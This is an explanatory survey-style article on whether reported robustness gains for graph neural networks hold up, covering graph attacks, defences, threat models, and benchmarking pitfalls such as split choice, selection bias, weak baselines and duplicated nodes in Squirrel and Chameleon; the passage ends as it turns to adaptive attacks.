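# Do reported robustness gains in graph machine learning survive re-evaluation, and how should robustness be benchmarked?

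## What does it mean to claim that a graph neural network is robust?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Social networks and records of payments between accounts are also graphs. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default choice for data with relational structure, with uses from recommendation to weather forecasting.

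A GNN relies on a node's neighbours to make predictions, so anyone who can alter edges can influence those predictions. For example, *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes how a fraudster can pass for a customer in good standing by making a few transactions with such customers. Since 2018, researchers have published many attacks of this kind and many models meant to withstand them. Calling such a model robust means claiming that its accuracy stays high after someone or something has corrupted the graph. This claim has no definite meaning unless the paper states who may change the graph, by how much, when, and with what knowledge of the model.

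### Node classification and the GCN layer

The usual test is node classification. Every node has a feature vector, some nodes have class labels, and the model must predict the labels of the others. The standard datasets are Cora and Citeseer, two small citation networks. The version of Cora that Kipf and Welling (2016) used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics, and each paper's 1,433 features record which words occur in it. They trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic. The features and links of all the other papers, including the test papers, were available during training, which makes the task transductive.

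Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), became the undefended baseline of the robustness literature. Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and $X$ for the matrix of features, with one row per node. One GCN layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \tilde A=A+I,\qquad H^{(0)}=X.$$

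Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features enter the sum. $\tilde D$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of edges, including the self-edge. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. For each node $i$, the layer takes a weighted sum over $i$ and its neighbours, giving each node $j$ in the sum the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away, and an attacker can change a node's prediction without changing the node itself.

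A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that takes $X$ as input and ignores $A$, so no change to the edges, before or after training, can alter its output. But removing the edge information reduced the accuracy of Kipf and Welling's model from 81.5% to 55.1% on Cora and from 70.3% to 46.5% on Citeseer. The MLP is still a useful baseline, because once an attack pushes a GNN's accuracy below the MLP's, the user would do better to ignore the graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a summary measure that counts only the area between a model's accuracy curve under attack and the flat line of the MLP.

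### A worked example

Strip the GCN down to one layer without weights. A target node has the value +1 and two neighbours, also at +1. The model scores the target by the mean over itself and its neighbours and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. At the start the score is $3/3=1$. Now an attacker adds $k$ edges from the target to nodes with the value −1:

$$s(k)=\frac{3-k}{3+k}.$$

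One added edge lowers the score to 0.5, two lower it to 0.2, and three lower it to zero. A fourth lowers it to $-1/7$, which flips the prediction. The target's own value is still +1, so an MLP would classify it as before.

Deleting an edge to a neighbour at +1 also lowers the sum by one, so no combination of three changes can make the score negative, though some set of four can. This answer is exact for this target and this model, but nobody can enumerate the possibilities like this for a real GNN on a real graph.

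### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, may change and knows. Timing matters most for the mathematics. In an evasion attack the defender trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then alters the graph on which the finished model makes its predictions. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $y$ for the true labels and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, the attacker solves

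$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A,X),y\big).$$

In a poisoning attack the alteration comes before training, so the altered graph $\tilde A$ also determines the weights:

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X),y\big).$$

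The set $\Phi(A)$ contains every graph within the attacker's budget of $\Delta$ edge changes, or $\|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta$, where the factor of two appears because each undirected edge occupies two entries of the matrix. Poisoning is harder to solve because each candidate graph requires retraining the model.

The same altered graph can do little harm under evasion, where the model is trained on the clean graph, but great harm under poisoning, where it is trained on the altered one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, a variant of Cora. When they gave the altered graph to a GCN trained on the clean one, its accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. A GCN trained on the altered graph had an accuracy of about one half or less, even when tested on the clean graph. Good results under evasion are therefore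 no evidence of robustness to poisoning.

A local attack targets the prediction for one chosen node. The attacker usually tries to reduce the node's classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is negative when the node is misclassified. Papers then report the share of chosen nodes that the model still classifies correctly. A global attack targets accuracy over the whole test set with one shared budget, so the attacker must also decide which nodes are worth attacking.

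Budgets are absolute or relative, and the choice affects how strong an attack is on different nodes. A common local budget is the target's degree plus two. For the target in the worked example, that allows four changes, exactly enough for the attack to succeed. For a node with one neighbour, it allows three changes, or 300% of its degree, while for a node with 50 neighbours it allows 52, or 104%. Global budgets are usually a percentage of all edges. Five per cent of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges is 399 changes.

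Attackers differ in what they know. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* by Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's parameters and the labels, a grey-box attacker as one who has the training data and labels but not the model, and a black-box attacker as one who has neither the parameters nor the labels. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) reports that grey-box attackers usually train their own surrogate model on the same labelled data and compute an attack on it. When they then apply that attack to the model under test, it is called a transfer attack.

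An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Suppose a defence deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. An attacker who doesn't know this will waste changes on edges that the defence removes, while one who does will consider only edges that it keeps.

### The standard attacks

Nettack, one of five attacks that recur throughout the literature, is a local attack introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018). Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity between the layers, so the exact effect of any single change is quick to compute. The algorithm repeatedly makes the edge or feature change that most reduces the target's margin, while keeping the degree distribution and the co-occurrence of features close to the original. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of target nodes correctly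 when trained on the clean graph and 1% when retrained after a direct attack. When the attacker could alter only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the retrained GCN classified 67% correctly.

Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and differentiates through the whole training run to estimate how each edge change would affect the loss after training. It then makes the change estimated to do the most damage, and repeats. Changing 5% of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, where the GCN then did worse than a logistic regression on the features alone.

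The other three use gradients in simpler ways. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix once and flips the edges with the most favourable gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces each yes-or-no edge flip with a probability, improves the probabilities by gradient steps while keeping their sum within the budget, and then samples the flips. PGD needs memory for every possible pair of nodes, which rules out large graphs. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) presented PR-BCD in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. It works on a random block of pairs at a time, keeping the promising ones and resampling the rest. They used it to run global attacks on a graph of 2.4 million nodes.

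### Families of defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether each changes the graph, the training or the architecture, then examined seven prominent ones.

| What changes | Defence | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little |
| Graph | SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation |
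| Graph | ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph and the GNN's weights in alternation |
| Training | GRAND | Spreads randomly masked features over neighbourhoods and trains an MLP to give consistent predictions on the copies |
| Architecture | RGCN | Represents nodes by Gaussian distributions and gives less weight to features with high variance |
| Architecture | GNNGuard | Filters edges at every layer by the similarity of the nodes they join |
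| Architecture | Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted mean over neighbours with a smooth version of the median |

Several of these defences came from examining what one attack did to one graph. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that attacks tend to link a target to nodes unlike it. In one case, Nettack removed the target's edge to a node that shared some words with it and added edges to two nodes that shared none. Their defence, Jaccard-GCN, scores each edge by dividing the number of features present at both ends by the number present at either end, and removes low-scoring edges before training.

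Jin and colleagues studied Metattack's traces in the same spirit. The altered adjacency matrix had higher rank, and the new edges joined nodes with very different features. ProGNN therefore searches for a graph $S$ that minimises

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X).$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the input graph. The others favour few edges, low rank and similar features at the two ends of an edge ($\hat L$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from $S$). Modelling a filter on the changes Metattack tends to make is a sensible way to find a defence, but testing that filter against Metattack is a poor way to confirm that it works, since we would expect it to do well there.

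The median has a different rationale, which is to limit the effect of extreme values. If the attacker in the worked example links the target to two nodes at −3 instead of −1, the mean turns negative, but the median of the five values is still +1. A median fails only when about half of the inputs are bad, whereas a single extreme value can move a mean arbitrarily far. Geisler and colleagues proved that their soft version of the median keeps this property, but noted that the property alone does not prove adversarial robustness.

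### What a published claim looks like

The evidence for a new defence is typically a table comparing its accuracy with a GCN's on Cora or Citeseer after Nettack or Metattack has altered the graph. Software makes these tables easy to produce. The tutorial example in *DeepRobust* (2020), which describes a widely known library of attacks and defences, loads a copy of Cora that Metattack has already altered, tests Jaccard-GCN on it, and then tests a GCN for comparison.

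Part of one table from Geisler and colleagues serves as an example, though the attack is PR-BCD. The graph is Cora-ML, and the attack budget is 10% of the edges.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gain over GCN under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.827 | 0.645 | – |
| RGCN | 0.819 | 0.664 | 0.019 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.022 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.781 | 0.724 | 0.079 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.107 |

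A reader would conclude that all four defences help and that the last helps a good deal. Behind the numbers stand decisions that could each have gone otherwise:

- The model that the attack was computed on. Here it was the GCN, so the baseline faced an attack made for it and the defences faced a transfer attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found transfer so common in this field that papers often do not mention it.
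- Evasion or poisoning, and the size of the budget.
- The split of the nodes. Geisler and colleagues drew 20 training nodes per class and averaged over three random seeds and splits; Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes and used five splits. Accuracies from the two papers are not comparable.
- Tuning. An author may search carefully for the new model's hyperparameters and leave the GCN at its defaults, or may choose hyperparameters by looking at results that should have served only for the final test.
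- The target nodes, in a local attack. Zügner and colleagues took 40 correctly classified nodes per split: the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. Many later papers copied the recipe. Ngo and colleagues object that it may underrepresent nodes of high degree, which are harder to attack, and so flatter the attacks.
- The attack that ends up in print. The author may report one attack for every model, or the most damaging of several for each.

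None of this implies bad faith, and Geisler and colleagues also attacked their defence directly in further experiments. A later section covers how the defences perform against attacks built for them.

### A failed attack proves little

True robust accuracy is the accuracy on the worst graph within the budget. An attack algorithm searches for that graph and returns some graph $\tilde A_{\text{found}}$, which may not be the worst. Hence

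$$\min_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\text{accuracy}(\tilde A)\ \le\ \text{accuracy}(\tilde A_{\text{found}}).$$

Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst allowed change. A successful attack proves that a prediction is fragile, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and the reported accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change can alter a given prediction, provides a lower bound.

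In the worked example, an attack that considers only deletions would fail at any budget. Even if it removes both neighbours, the target still has its own value and the score is still +1. An experimenter who tried only this attack would report perfect robustness for a prediction that four added edges overturn.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because the bound may be tight for one model and loose for the other. If an attack comes close to the worst case for a GCN but not for a defence, the defence will appear more robust even when its true robust accuracy is no higher. In the specimen table, the bound is probably tightest in the GCN's row. The gains in the last column could be real, but the experiment cannot show how much of them comes from looser bounds for the defences.

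### Random noise and distribution shift

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst allowed change, while robustness to noise concerns the average over random changes, such as links recorded by mistake. The two can differ widely. In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues on Cora-ML, a GCN still classified 61% of targets correctly after random additions of edges, against 1% after Nettack. Their random attack was harsher than neutral noise, because it joined the target only to nodes of other classes. In the worked example, suppose that half of a large graph's nodes are at +1 and half at −1, and add four edges at random. The prediction flips only if all four lead to nodes at −1, which happens about once in 16 trials, whereas an attacker who chooses the edges can flip it every time.

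A guarantee against worst-case changes to a graph also covers random changes of the same kind and within the same budget. Robustness to random changes does not imply robustness to worst-case ones, so testing only random edge deletion does not show how well a model withstands an attacker.

Distribution shift is a separate problem in which the test data come from a different source or period than the training data, without anyone necessarily having corrupted them. If a model is trained on papers up to 2015 and applied to papers from 2025, vocabulary and citation habits will differ across the whole graph, and a budget of edge changes does not describe that difference.

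## How much do splits, tuning and datasets decide which model wins?

Two of the defences in the table from Geisler and colleagues beat a GCN under attack by only about two percentage points. Gaps of this size also appear between GNNs on clean graphs, often for reasons that have little to do with architecture. Redrawing the training nodes, searching longer for hyperparameters or using a faulty dataset can each produce such a gap. Robustness comparisons have all of these problems as well as the added complication of an attack, so it helps to know first how large the effects are on clean graphs.

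### Random splits

In the field's early years, researchers compared many new GNNs on only three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), using one fixed split of each, the Planetoid split. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) tested whether the resulting rankings held on other splits. They compared the GCN with three more elaborate models. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GraphSAGE transforms a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. MoNet learns the filter that the GCN fixes in advance.

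Every model had two layers and the same optimiser, stopping rule, parameter limit, and grid search over learning rate, layer width, regularisation and dropout. The first test used the Planetoid split and one other random split of the same sizes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Cora, Planetoid | Cora, other split | Citeseer, Planetoid | Citeseer, other split | PubMed, Planetoid | PubMed, other split |
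|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | **79.0** | 69.5 | **68.6** | **79.0** | 69.5 |
| GAT | **82.8** | 77.9 | **71.0** | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | **70.7** |
| GraphSAGE (max-pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The winner changes on all three datasets when the split changes. On PubMed, the GCN drops from first place to a tie for last and loses 9.5 points, while the gap between the best and worst models on either split is less than three points. Two papers that each used only one of these splits would have named different winners, each with some confidence. The models' scores also tend to rise and fall together, because some draws of 20 labelled nodes per class are more informative than others. A useful comparison therefore takes the difference between two models on the same split and averages it over many splits.

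The main experiment took that approach, with eight datasets, 100 random splits of each and 20 random initialisations per split. No model was best on every dataset, and on five of the eight the second- and third-best models were within one point of the best. Over all datasets and splits, the plain GCN did best, averaging 99.4% of the top score on each split. MoNet averaged 99.0%, GraphSAGE with mean aggregation 98.3% and GAT 95.9%.

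GAT's mean accuracy on Amazon Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, was pulled down by 138 of its 2,000 runs, which ended below 40%. Its median was close to that of the other GNNs. Shchur and colleagues also chose one configuration per model by its average accuracy on Cora and Citeseer and used it for all eight datasets, so a GAT tuned for the Amazon graphs might have done better. The GCN and MoNet beat every baseline that used only features or only edges on all eight datasets. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that combining features and edges helps, but much weaker evidence about which GNN combines them best.

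### Selection bias

A fair comparison needs separate data for model selection and risk assessment, even when every model gets the same hyperparameter search. Model selection means choosing hyperparameters on validation data, and risk assessment means estimating how well the chosen model performs on separate test data. In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) checked how well published work separated the two in graph classification, where a model assigns one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. They found that none of four well-known models for this task came with code for model selection. They could not tell whether the published accuracies for two of the models, DiffPool and ECC, came from test or validation data. The paper on a third, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), openly reported validation accuracy.

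When hyperparameters are chosen by validation accuracy, the winning configuration's score tends to overestimate its true accuracy. Each score depends partly on which examples happened to land in the validation set, so the highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as good hyperparameters.

The dataset PROTEINS gives a realistic size for an illustration. It has 1,113 graphs, which leaves about 100 for validation under the protocol that Errica and colleagues adopted. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 100 examples is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}$, or 4 points. Suppose that the configurations of a model have true accuracies spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and treat both spreads as normal and independent. If $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws, the configuration with the best validation score among $m$ has, on average,

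$$\text{validation score}=80+c_m\sqrt{2^2+4^2},\qquad \text{true accuracy}=80+c_m\frac{2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+4^2}}.$$

| Configurations tried | Validation score of the winner | True accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 81.0 |
| 50 | 90.1 | 82.0 |

Suppose two architectures are equally good, but an author tries 50 configurations of the new one and runs the old one only at its default settings. The new model appears to win by 10 points on validation data. On a test set that wasn't used for tuning, its lead shrinks to two points, because the chosen configuration really is two points more accurate than an average one. The old model would gain the same two points from the same search. A separate test set therefore removes the overstatement, but the comparison is still unfair unless both models get equal tuning budgets.

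Real inflation is often smaller than in this example, because configurations scored on the same test data have correlated random errors. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, found a published method whose code chose its learning rate and weight decay by test accuracy averaged over ten seeds, and repeated that procedure for two GNNs and an MLP. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and by at most 0.91 over 15 pairs of dataset and model. The inflation can be larger in other tasks, such as graph-level anomaly detection, where a model must pick out unusual graphs. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) reports gaps of about four points on this task between choosing training checkpoints with the test labels and choosing them without. For two of the detectors, CVTGAD and GOOD-D, the gain was no larger than selection on pure noise could produce.

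Defences against attacks can also be tuned on the wrong data. If an author chooses Jaccard-GCN's threshold for deleting edges using accuracy under the same attack and on the same test nodes as the final results, they have tuned on the test set, even if they kept the clean validation data separate.

Errica and colleagues then re-ran five GNNs on nine datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts. For each part in turn, they chose hyperparameters using only the other nine, trained the best configuration three times and tested it on the held-out part. With 32 to 72 configurations per model, this took more than 47,000 training runs. Average validation accuracy was never below test accuracy, as the theory predicts, and most test accuracies differed from the published ones.

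Two of their baselines ignore edges, yet they scored higher than the best GNN on three datasets. One counts the nodes of each type in a graph and passes the counts to a small MLP. It scored 78.4% on the protein dataset D&D, against 76.6% for the best GNN, and 75.8% on PROTEINS, against 73.7%. The other, a similar network, scored 65.2% on ENZYMES, against 59.6%. The standard deviations across the ten parts run from two to eight points on these datasets, so the baselines' lead is uncertain, but the GNNs showed no advantage from using the edges. They showed a clear advantage on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, where GIN scored 80.0% and the baseline 69.8%.

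### Graph transformers against tuned GNNs

By 2024 the leading models were graph transformers, which let every node attend to any other node, not only to its neighbours. The papers introducing them reported large gains over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE in node classification. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) ran a thorough hyperparameter search for the three older models on 18 datasets, from Chameleon with 890 nodes to the co-purchase network ogbn-products with 2.4 million. They varied the learning rate over three values from 0.001 to 0.01, the hidden width over 64, 256 and 512, the dropout rate over four values from 0.2 to 0.7, and the depth from one layer to ten. They also tried the models with and without normalisation, and with and without residual connections, which add a transformed copy of a layer's input to its output. They retrained the transformers over the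 same ranges to keep the comparison fair.

On 17 of the 18 datasets, the best model was one of the three classic ones. The table shows six of them, with standard deviations over five runs. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for ogbn-proteins, where they are areas under the ROC curve (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

| Dataset | Best classic GNN | Earlier published score | Score after tuning | Best graph transformer |
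|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 81.6 | 85.1 ± 0.7 | 84.8 ± 0.9 |
| Amazon Photo | GraphSAGE | 94.6 | 96.8 ± 0.2 | 96.6 ± 0.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 71.7 | 73.5 ± 0.1 | 73.5 ± 0.2 |
| pokec | GCN | 75.5 | 86.3 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 |
| ogbn-proteins | GAT | 72.0 | 85.0 ± 0.5 | 79.9 ± 0.5 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 73.7 | 91.3 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.6 |

Tuning added between two and 18 points in these rows, more than enough to erase the transformers' apparent lead. The classic models then won, but on about a dozen of the 17 datasets the winner's lead over the best transformer is smaller than one standard deviation, and their only clear win on a large graph is on ogbn-proteins. The experiment shows that the transformers' published advantage depended on poorly tuned baselines, but not that the classic models are better.

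Some of what Luo and colleagues did also goes beyond tuning. Their GCN has residual connections, which are a small and well-known change to the architecture. When they removed these connections on Roman-Empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 74.8%, close to the earlier published score. Giving both sides residual connections is reasonable when testing whether attention across the whole graph is worth having, but not when measuring how good the 2016 GCN was.

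Later studies mostly found the same. *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) extended the approach to predictions about whole graphs. Its improved classic GNNs ranked in the top three on all 14 datasets and first on eight. The transformers' scores came from the original papers, because retraining had not produced better ones. In *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026) removed learned aggregation altogether. They computed simple statistics of the neighbours' features, such as the mean or the maximum, and repeated this over several steps. They then added the results to each node's own features and trained a well-tuned MLP on the combined set. The MLP matched or beat the best GNNs and graph transformers on 12 of 14 benchmarks. The exceptions were Roman-Empire and Minesweeper, where the best GNNs have 10 to 15 layers and depend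 on residual connections.

Across published results, neither graph transformers nor models that pass messages between neighbours, such as the GCN, have a decisive lead. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Message-passing models held the top score on 47.2% of the datasets with enough papers to compare, and graph transformers on 39.1%. These shares had been stable for two years.

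### Duplicate pages in Squirrel and Chameleon

Tuning all models equally does not make a comparison reliable if the dataset leaks the test answers. Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of linked Wikipedia articles, and the task is to sort the articles into five classes by monthly traffic. For years they were among six standard datasets for heterophily, where linked nodes tend to differ in class. Researchers designed many GNNs for heterophily and reported large gains on these two networks.

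In *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found groups of nodes with exactly the same neighbours and traffic. In Squirrel, for instance, 48 nodes shared the same 15 neighbours and a traffic figure of 370,193. Two real articles might have the same links, but traffic is a whole number between zero and 850,000, so large groups that match on both are almost certainly copies of one page. By this test, 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 were duplicates.

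Random splits spread the copies across the training and test sets. A model can then classify a test node by finding a training node with the same neighbours and using its label, without learning anything about traffic. GraphSAGE, trained on the original data, classified 74.9% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46.2% of the other nodes. Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates and re-ran 17 models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each model's rank in brackets.

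| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9 (1) | 35.9 (10) | 77.9 (1) | 40.6 (4) |
| GloGNN | 61.2 (3) | 35.1 (14) | 70.0 (3) | 25.9 (17) |
| FAGCN | 47.6 (4) | 41.1 (1) | 64.2 (5) | 41.9 (1) |
| GCN | 39.1 (6) | 39.5 (2) | 50.2 (10) | 40.9 (3) |

FSGNN and GloGNN, both built for heterophily, led the GCN on Squirrel by 30 and 22 points before duplicates were removed, and trailed it afterward. The smaller size of the filtered graphs cannot be the main cause, since the GCN lost nothing on Squirrel while FSGNN lost 33 points. Evidently the models differed in how well they could exploit the duplicates, and the old rankings largely measured that ability.

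Three of the other standard datasets, Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, have different faults. They contain between 183 and 251 web pages each, so results vary widely between splits, and one class in Texas has a single member. Researchers still use these datasets. Ritzert looked at 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common groups of benchmarks and found the old heterophilous datasets in 42.4% of them. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, every method other than an MLP scores below the best MLP result in the literature.

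### Sparse features and missing data

Even a dataset without errors can fail to separate robust models from fragile ones. Many papers propose GNNs that tolerate missing node features, and usually test them by deleting feature entries at random from Cora, Citeseer or PubMed. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* that most entries in these word features are already zero (98.7% in Cora, 99.2% in Citeseer and 90.0% in PubMed).

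The average Cora paper has about 18 recorded words out of a possible 1,433. If someone deletes half of all entries at random and the model fills the gaps with zeros, only about 0.6% of the values change, because most entries are already zero. The model still gets about nine words from each paper, along with those left in the papers it cites.

Ferrini and colleagues also give a theorem. Let $I(Y;X)$ be the mutual information between labels and features, which measures how much the features reveal about the labels, and let $\tilde X$ be the features with some entries missing. For $n$ nodes with $d$ binary features each, if every entry goes missing independently with probability $\mu$, then

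$$-\,n\,d\,\mu\,h_2(\mathbb{E}[s(X)])\ \le\ I(Y;\tilde X)-I(Y;X)\ \le\ 0,$$

where $s(X)$ is the share of entries that are zero and $h_2$ is the binary entropy, which is one bit when half of the entries are zero and approaches nothing as nearly all of them are. At Cora's sparsity it is about 0.1 bits. Sparse features therefore put a lower ceiling on the information that can be lost.

The bound is still very high because it adds up the possible loss over every entry. Cora has 3.9 million entries, which gives a bound of roughly $380{,}000\,\mu$ bits, but the labels of its 2,708 papers in seven classes contain at most 7,600 bits in total. Once more than 2% of the entries are missing, the bound does not rule out losing everything the features reveal about the labels. The theorem gives a reason to suspect sparse datasets, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

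They do so fairly well. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, all the methods kept a high F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) until 85–90% of the entries were missing. Ferrini and colleagues then tried four datasets with few features and hardly any zeros:

- Synthetic has 1,000 nodes with five random features each, and a fixed two-layer GCN assigns the labels, so a GNN can certainly solve the task when the data are complete.
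- Air has 430 environmental sensors with seven measurements each.
- Electric has 2,000 electrical sensors with five measurements each.
- Tadpole has 555 patients with 15 clinical and imaging measurements each, and the task is to predict a diagnosis.

Here scores fell much earlier, though less sharply on Tadpole, and the methods' scores diverged. On Electric, with all the features of randomly chosen nodes deleted, the average F1 over all deletion rates ranged from 0.45 for the method GOODIE to 0.87 for FairAC.

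The way values were deleted also affected the rankings. Real data often go missing for a reason, as when heavier patients are less willing to report their weight. On Synthetic, GOODIE ranked first under uniform random deletion, with 0.77, but last when the values most informative about a node's class were more likely to be deleted, with 0.59. A simple baseline that fills gaps with zeros and marks the missing entries in the input to an ordinary GNN performed well in most settings, without assuming anything about why values were missing. On Electric, however, FairAC beat it under four of the five kinds of deletion. The real datasets are small, so there is some doubt about how well these rankings generalize, though the early drop in scores also appeared on larger versions of Synthetic.

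### The charge that graph benchmarks are poor

The most general criticism comes from Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*. They argue that popular datasets are often too small to separate models (Mutag has 188 graphs), that evaluation protocols vary from paper to paper, and that authors celebrate tiny gains on tasks of little practical interest. They also object that many benchmark graphs have no good justification. Traffic datasets, for example, connect two sensors if they are closer than a threshold chosen by rule of thumb. Citation links are natural, but a paper's text may predict its topic better than its citations do.

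They support the charge with experiments of their own. In one, they replaced the edges of molecules with a Cayley graph, a fixed, regular pattern that carries no chemical information, and trained three GNNs on three datasets. By their count, the Cayley graph matched or beat the real one in five of the nine cases. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the Cayley graph had the higher average in only three cases, and on one dataset, molbbbp, the real graph helped two of the GNNs by six and eight points.

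In a second experiment, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retuned GINE, a variant of GIN that uses edge features, on the large molecular dataset PCQM4Mv2. For years, papers had compared graph transformers on this dataset with baseline scores from 2021. Retuning reduced GINE's error from the published 0.1195 to 0.0913, and adding structural features reduced it to 0.0898, while transformers had reached 0.083 to 0.091. Part of the improvement came from size, since the new version has 22.7 million parameters and the old one 3.8 million, but several of the transformers are larger than both.

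Their third experiment tests a re-evaluation by Platonov and colleagues, who had introduced new heterophilous datasets, including Roman-Empire, and found that standard GNNs almost always beat specialised ones. Platonov and colleagues had added a two-layer MLP after every aggregation step of the standard models, but ran the specialised models from their original code. Without the MLP and a few smaller additions, the GCN's accuracy on Roman-Empire fell from 73.7% to 44.4%, below all five specialised models that Luo and colleagues list for that dataset. The stripped GCN kept hyperparameters chosen for the fuller version, so 44.4% may understate its accuracy. The literature now includes accuracies of 44%, 74% and 91% for models called "GCN" on this dataset, so a robustness paper that uses the GCN as its undefended baseline has to specify which version it means.

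No direct rebuttal of the position paper seems to have appeared. Its discussion of alternative views notes that a neighbouring field, learning on three-dimensional structures such as proteins, has flourished with benchmarks drawn from real applications. Several of the researchers who wrote the position paper have since helped build a new benchmark suite, *GraphBench* (2025).

The best later evidence on baselines, from Ritzert, largely supports the charge. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value another paper had already reported for the same method on the same dataset. In 38.5% of cases, substituting the best value in the literature closed at least half of the gap between the method and the best known result. Some of this is selection bias again, because some of the best published scores will be lucky ones, and the extraction may have merged results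 from different protocols. The rates were lower on datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, whose public leaderboard lets authors look up strong scores. Ritzert excluded results under attack, so these figures describe only clean accuracy.

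## Do defences survive attacks designed against them?

Poorly tuned baselines and faulty datasets distort comparisons between GNNs even when nobody attacks the graph. Tests of defences have a further weakness because most papers use only transfer attacks, which measure how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

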